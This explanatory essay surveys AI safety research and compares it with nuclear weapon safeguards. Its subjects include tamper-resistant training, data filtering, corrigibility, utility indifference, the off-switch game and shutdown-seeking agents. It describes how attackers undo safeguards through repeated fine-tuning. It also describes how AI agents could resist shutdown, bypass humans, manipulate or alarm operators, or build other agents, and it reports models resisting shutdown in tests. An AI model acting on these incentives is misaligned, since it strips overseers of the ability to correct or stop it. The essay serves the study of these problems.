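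The deeper problem is that people can copy software, so an attacker who ruins a model can reload the original file and try again. The search in *TamperBench* allowed 360 tries on each model, with 40 settings for each of nine kinds of tampering. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Against a lock that allowed ten tries, the chance would be about 10%.

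Tamper resistance can still be useful if it makes an attack harder. Many people would give up if removing a safeguard took weeks of expert work instead of an afternoon. But that protects only against opponents with few resources, and the newest nuclear locks are held to a higher standard.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous ability by removing the relevant training data before training. Early atomic bombs had similar protection while crews kept the fissile capsule outside the bomb.

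O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered documents with knowledge relevant to biological threats out of the training data, then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Next, they tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about the subject. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with earlier defences, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

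Filtering a model's training data resists tampering much better than other defences, which survived several hundred steps of fine-tuning. This is probably because the attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model, whereas removing a model's refusals only requires uncovering what it already knows.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it along with the question, as a search tool might. Supplying it is like inserting the capsule in flight, except that no agency has custody of everything published on biology. A filtered model is therefore safest where its users can't easily find the missing material themselves.

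Filtering may work less well against hacking, because finding and repairing a flaw in a program takes most of the knowledge needed to exploit one. A developer could hardly filter out programming without making the product useless. Knowledge of biological threats may depend more on specialised documents that a developer can identify and remove.

A filter also needs a list of dangerous subjects to remove, which developers have to write in advance and may leave incomplete. Weapon designers don't need a list of possible accidents because a warhead has only one forbidden output, a nuclear explosion, and breaking one essential part prevents it. A language model has many forbidden outputs, from malicious code to instructions for making a poison, and it has no single part that is needed for all of them but not for harmless answers.

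### Layers with the same weaknesses

Each of these safeguards has gaps, so AI companies increasingly combine several, an approach known as defence in depth. It works only if the safeguards fail in different circumstances, which is also why weapon designers try to rule out causes of failure that safeguards share.

Alignment techniques are meant to make an AI system's own behaviour safe. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) considered whether each of seven such techniques would be vulnerable to seven general failure modes.

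The seven failure modes are:

- The technique costs too much, in money or performance, for developers to use it.
- AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in its training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Several AI systems collude.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
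- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- A model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

The table shows how many of the seven problems Dung and Mai assign to each technique in their own summary table.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer | 5 |
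| Learning from AI feedback | An AI system rates the answers, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue, and a human judge picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
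| Iterated amplification | A person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger one on the results | 2 |

The first three techniques are the cheapest, and they share five failure modes. Dung and Mai think this is because all three rely on the standard way of training language models, and conclude that depending on these three alone would be risky. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the problems, but they are so expensive that companies may not adopt them. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model's good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations.

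Debate and representation engineering look promising together because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. According to the summary table, dangerous behaviour in new situations is the only problem that could defeat both. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general-purpose system, or that the two can be combined.

Dung and Mai reached these results by reasoning about the techniques, not by experiment, and call them exploratory and uncertain. Their discussion is also less favourable than their table in places. For example, they suggest that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, although the table lists it as vulnerable to neither. A shared failure mode means that one condition could defeat two techniques, but the analysis doesn't estimate how likely that is. It is therefore a reason not to calculate the combined risk by multiplying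 failure rates, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

Weapon designers can measure the temperatures at which a weak link and a strong link fail, so they have stronger grounds than AI developers for expecting their safeguards to fail at different times. Several alignment techniques adjust the same neural network by similar methods, and nobody has comparable measurements of what would make each one fail.

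Dung and Mai recommend that researchers favour techniques with unusual failure modes, even if those techniques are less reliable on their own. Suppose an existing safeguard fails one time in ten. Adding a second that fails three times in ten, but independently, reduces the chance that both fail to three in a hundred, while adding one that fails in exactly the same cases as the first leaves it at one in ten.

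The same reasoning favours combining hardware locks with safeguards in the model. Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting a model's weights so that it runs only on approved chips with its safeguards in place. An attacker would then have no copy to practise on, which would largely restore the limit on tries that makes a coded lock effective. The developer could no longer publish the weights, and the protection would again depend on the enclosure. Commanders can change a PAL code that has leaked, but if someone extracted the weights even once, they could make unlimited copies that the developer could not recall.

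## Can an AI system be given no reason to defeat its off switch?

Chip locks, tamper-resistant training and data filters restrain someone who may try to get past them. When the threat is the AI system itself, its builders can also try to design its goals so that it gains nothing by defeating a safeguard.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, call this error-tolerant agent design. They expect programmers to make mistakes in specifying a system's goals, and they want a system that still accepts correction. Programmers can easily correct an ordinary program by shutting it down and changing the code. But a system more intelligent than people might acquire other hardware, rewrite its own software or create further agents, so its programmers could lose control of it if it had an incentive to resist correction.

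In this research, an agent is usually a program that chooses the action with the highest expected score on a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. An agent has a reason to do something only in the sense that doing it raises the expected score. An agent with almost any goal scores higher if it keeps running, so it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent that understands what its programmers meant still has this reason, because it acts on the goal they actually gave it.

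### Corrigibility and the non-adversarial principle

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its programmers' attempts to correct it. They set at least four conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
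- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other agents.

Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing an agent for deception or for blocking its off switch leaves its original incentive in place, so the penalty only encourages it to look for a form of deception that the programmers' definition does not cover. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

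Searches turn up solutions that nobody thought to exclude. In a 2002 experiment that Soares and colleagues cite, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. The search produced this circuit without a model of its designers or a goal of outwitting them.

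Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle generalizes the objection. According to Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, programmers should never run a computation that is searching for ways to hurt them, even if they expect the search to fail. For example, they should first build a system that would not try to reach the internet, and then disconnect it anyway as a fallback. Similarly, nuclear power plants are designed not to melt down but have containment shells in case they do.

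The principle is difficult to apply because an incentive removed in one place tends to reappear in another. Arbital gives several examples. If programmers reward an agent for having a shutdown button, it has a reason to keep the button unpressed. If they reward it for the button being pressed whenever people want that, it has a reason to stop people from wanting it. If they reward it for shutting down after a press, it may first build another agent to finish its task. Programmers might try to keep the agent from considering the button, but any accurate picture of its surroundings would include the button.

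### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues study the simple case of an agent with a shutdown button. They want a utility function that makes the agent shut down when someone presses the button but gives it no reason to cause or prevent the press. The agent should pursue its normal goal unless the button is pressed, and it should build other agents only if they also obey the button.

Suppose an agent expects to score 10 points if it keeps working and 4 if it shuts down. Lowering the chance that its off switch is pressed by one percentage point gains it 0.06 points on average, so it will give up any smaller number of points to do so. If shutting down scores 15 instead, the agent has a reason to get the switch pressed. If it can't reach the switch itself, it might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press it.

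Setting the shutdown score to 10 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. Utility indifference, a technique from the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, keeps the two scores equal by adjusting them as the agent goes along. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent takes an action *a* and then learns whether anyone has pressed the button. If nobody has, it receives its normal utility, *U*ₙ. If somebody has, it receives a shutdown utility, *U*ₛ, plus a compensation

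*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press, *a*]

Here E is the expected value. The compensation exactly offsets what the agent loses by shutting down, so its expected score is the same with or without a press. It will not give up any of that score, however small the amount, to make a press more or less likely.

For the same reason, it will not give up anything to keep the switch working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. In the illustrative figures below, software that stops the machines on command costs slightly more to write, and software that ignores the command would be disastrous in a shutdown.

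| Software | Normal utility | Shutdown utility | Compensation | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Obeys the button | 99.9 | 0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores the button, because the compensation makes up for all the utility lost in the disaster. It would make the same choice if the shutdown utility were minus a billion. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but Soares and colleagues report that it makes agents take bad gambles by acting as if they held false beliefs.

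The compensation also gives the agent an incentive to press the button after bad luck. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the compensation raises the score after a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

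Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical choices might fix the problem with the coin, but they see the neglect of the switch as harder. They also point out that "shut down" needs a definition. A machine that stops instantly may endanger people nearby, and dismantling a half-finished building safely could require part of the system to run for days. They concluded in 2015 that nobody had a solution.

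### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot designed to have a positive reason to keep its off switch. The robot tries to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It therefore treats a human pressing the switch as evidence that its plan is bad, whereas it would not treat a power cut caused by lightning that way.

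The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide. Suppose that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

A human who judges perfectly allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone.

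Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

If the human errs one time in ten (*e* = 0.1), the expected value of deferring to the human is 5, which is still much better than acting at once. At *e* = 0.4 the two options are equal, and above that the robot does better by bypassing the human.

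The limit on human error depends on how confident the robot is. If it believes the action is good with probability *q*, where *q* is at least one half, acting is worth 20*q* − 10 and deferring to a human with error rate *e* is worth 10*q* − 10*e*. Deferring is better only when *e* is less than 1 − *q*, so the human must be wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 99% sure defers only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time. Greater confidence weakens the incentive to defer, even when the confidence is justified.

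These figures assume that human errors are equally common whatever the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people err less often when the error would be more serious, which gives an AI system more reason to defer to them on serious decisions. They also accept that some people should not have the switch, such as a toddler being taken to preschool by a self-driving car.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the robot has to infer what the human wants from a signal. A robot facing a fully rational human never disables the switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot can leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants, and even then it may not. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that this kind of agent shuts down appropriately if several conditions hold,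 including that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed. The second condition is hard to meet outside a model, because people often want to stop a system over something it has not seen.

### When the robot starts from a wrong belief

The robot's calculation also depends on its prior, the probability it assigns to the action being good before the human responds. Consider a case where the true probability is 0.6, but a programming error sets the robot's prior to 0.99, and the human errs one time in twenty. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it bypasses the human. At the true probability, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.5.

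*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes this objection through a series of small games. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general method behind the off-switch game. In one of Carey's games, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and a safe one is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It then prefers the risky action whatever the human tells it, because the risky action looks better to it in both cases.

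In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and the risky action is worth −50. The average loss is 2.5 per game, more than the human's maximum gain of 2. A shutdown command that the robot can ignore does not help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

The error that makes shutdown necessary can therefore also remove the robot's reason to accept it, which in weapon safety terms is a common-cause failure. Uncertainty helps only if the robot doubts the right things, and a programmer who gets the robot's goals wrong may make the same mistake about what it should doubt.

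Carey gets better results by hard-coding the robot to shut down on command. The human can then order the safe action and switch off any robot that starts the risky one. Working robots score 1 and faulty ones score 0, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot is still dangerous if it can find a route on which it never receives the command.

Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and that still works if they have made large errors elsewhere. The rest of the system should have no reason to remove the module and a slight reason to keep it. He thought it feasible to describe such a system, but he did not build one. His proposal reduces the amount of code that has to be correct, much as a strong link spares engineers from predicting how every nearby cable will behave in a fire. The system's incentives toward the module still have to be right.

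### A system that seeks its own shutdown

Some researchers have proposed making shutdown the agent's main goal, an idea the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson develop in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025). Conitzer (2026) reports in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that they discuss offering the agent access to its shutdown button in return for completing a task, and setting things up so that an agent with dangerous abilities could reach the button by itself.

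Conitzer describes how such a safety valve might work. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, with a simple shutdown button between them. Its main goal is to shut itself down quickly and without side effects. If it can't, its second goal is to be useful. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability worth worrying about would let the agent escape it. For example, the designers could set up a public website that triggers shutdown as soon as the agent visits it. An agent that gained unrestricted internet access could then achieve its main goal at once, and would have no reason to use the access for anything else.

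This is the closest counterpart of a weak link, the part of a warhead that melts before the barrier around it fails. In both cases, the danger itself triggers the failure, and the designers have to make sure that it comes early enough. But a weak link does not have to choose to melt. Conitzer lists what a proof that the valve works would have to assume:

1. For every dangerous set of abilities, some lesser set is enough to reach the button.
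2. Developers will test a system with abilities between the two before they build the dangerous one.
3. That system will press the button immediately.
4. Developers will then stop building stronger systems.

The first assumption is harder to satisfy than its counterpart in a warhead. Engineers can place a strong link and a weak link together so that both get the same heat, but an AI system's abilities may grow at different rates. It might become very persuasive while still too weak at other tasks to escape the inner sandbox. Conitzer proposes adding an exit for each dangerous ability, such as puzzles about other people's beliefs that are easier than manipulating a person. He admits designers may misjudge which abilities need an exit.

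Manipulation is a particular problem because the agent must communicate with people to be useful. If its operators shut down any system that alarms them, an agent that seeks shutdown has a reason to alarm them. A threatening message might be enough, and writing one takes no exceptional ability. Letting the agent earn its shutdown by doing good work would weaken this incentive, as long as the work is easier than causing alarm and the agent believes that its operators will then shut it down. Designers would also have to rule out other drastic ways of securing shutdown, such as building more AI systems to keep itself switched off.

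Unwanted shutdown is also a problem. Conitzer imagines a society that depends on a powerful system, which eventually works out how to reach its shutdown button. Its operators could return to an older model, unless the system succeeded by using a widely published discovery that the older model could also use. He suggests relying on exits that a system either finds at once or never finds. This would help with exits that merely take a long time to work out, but a new discovery could still make an exit reachable.

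A melted weak link also disables a warhead permanently, whereas operators can restart software. After an inconvenient shutdown, they might strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Each repetition would raise the level of ability at which the valve opens, until that level was itself dangerous. Conitzer therefore presents the valve as an addition to other safeguards and warns against relying on it to make further AI progress safe.

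### Proofs for an agent with ranked goals

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate utilities in order of priority:

1. waiting for human approval;
2. keeping the off switch usable;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing the task.

Each utility has a weight, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that success at the task can never make up for bypassing the human. Suppose task outcomes score from −10 to +10 and have a weight of 0.01. Moving from the worst outcome to the best then adds only 0.2 to the total. On the first utility, which has a weight of 1, waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, so waiting adds 2 more to the total than acting. Nayebi proves that in a single round, an agent that maximises the total will always wait when it can, leave the switch working and tell the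 truth.

Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this agent defers even to a human who makes many mistakes. But it needs approval for every action. If it takes 1,000 actions and waits 30 seconds for each approval, it spends more than eight hours waiting.

Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm, because its human may approve bad actions. To show that people benefit overall, he has to assume that the human switches the agent off whenever the available information favours doing so, and that switching it off at the start would not be harmful. The first assumption fails if people approve requests without reading them.

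A second theorem extends the result to many rounds and to agents that create others, which inherit the same utilities. It allows for errors in learned utilities, but its conditions are very restrictive. Each safety margin must exceed 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where *M* is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task reward. The discount factor γ is the value of a reward one step from now as a fraction of its value today. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects can't exceed that utility's own weight, which is the smallest of the four safety weights and therefore less than a quarter of *M*, so γ must be below 1/9.

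Such an agent values a reward two steps away at little more than 1% of the same reward now, so it hardly plans ahead. The theorem's upper limit on the chance of failure also grows at least ninefold with each extra step. Over ten steps, this limit multiplies the allowance for error by more than 400 million. The theorem therefore gives no useful assurance about an agent doing a long task unless its learned utilities are almost perfect.

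Nayebi also shows that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible. Such a program could also solve the halting problem, which is provably impossible, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi acknowledges that the suggested measures of truthfulness and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but would need much richer training data for agents that use tools for hours.

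### Training agents to be neutral

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, proved earlier that under six assumptions about how an agent forms preferences, it will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers to keep running, and try to get it pressed if it prefers to stop. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) therefore proposes training agents to have no preference between futures of different lengths. Such an agent may prefer collecting two coins in five steps to collecting one coin in five steps, but it has no preference between any five-step future and any two-step one. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, the agent tries to do well however long it runs, and ignores how its actions affect the length of the run.

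The training method, DReST, reduces the reward when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agent then does best by choosing among the lengths at random and performing well within each one. Thornley and colleagues first showed in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025) that simple agents could learn this in gridworlds, small games where an agent moves between squares and collects coins.

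In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to new gridworlds and to two language models, Qwen and Llama. They then tested the language models in an unfamiliar setting where a model could give something up to influence the timing of its shutdown. They report that training cut Qwen's average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 0.59 to 0.01 for Qwen, and from 0.53 to zero for Llama.

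The second measure looks much better because it counts only the top choice. If the trained Qwen always took its most likely option, it would interfere on about one prompt in a hundred. But language models often pick an option at random, weighted by its probability. If Qwen had a 30% chance of interfering at each of ten independent opportunities, it would have a 97% chance of interfering at least once. The experiment is good evidence that the training carries over to an unfamiliar setting, but the remaining rate of interference is far too high for a safeguard that has to work every time.

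Neutrality can also make an agent less useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a gridworld where the agent can press a button to delay shutdown and so reach more coins. Suppose the best short run collects one coin and the best long run collects 100. An ordinary agent takes the long run, while a neutral agent that chooses each length half the time averages 50.5 coins. Cullen and colleagues found that their agents scored 11% or 18% higher than ordinary ones on a measure called usefulness, depending on the training algorithm. This result does not answer the objection, because the measure compares each run only with the best run of the same length, so both agents in the example would get a perfect score.

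A neutral agent also has no reason to spend resources on keeping its off switch working, which was the main weakness of utility indifference. In a post on *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the researchers reply that the agent would not spend resources on hiding anything either. If it built other agents that ignored shutdown, people would probably notice and could intervene. This seems plausible when concealment takes effort, but operators may fail to notice something the agent builds even if it doesn't try to hide it.

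Whether the loss of performance is worth accepting depends partly on how likely AI systems are to resist shutdown. Some leading models have resisted it in artificial tests, although clearer instructions often reduced or eliminated the resistance. Thorstad argues that neither these tests nor the existing theorems show that a system would resist when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe. An urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful, so an agent that cares about what people want has a reason to comply. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning and has the same weakness. The reasoning works if the agent gives enough weight to human preferences and interprets the request correctly, but people may be trying to switch it off because its goals or beliefs are mistaken.
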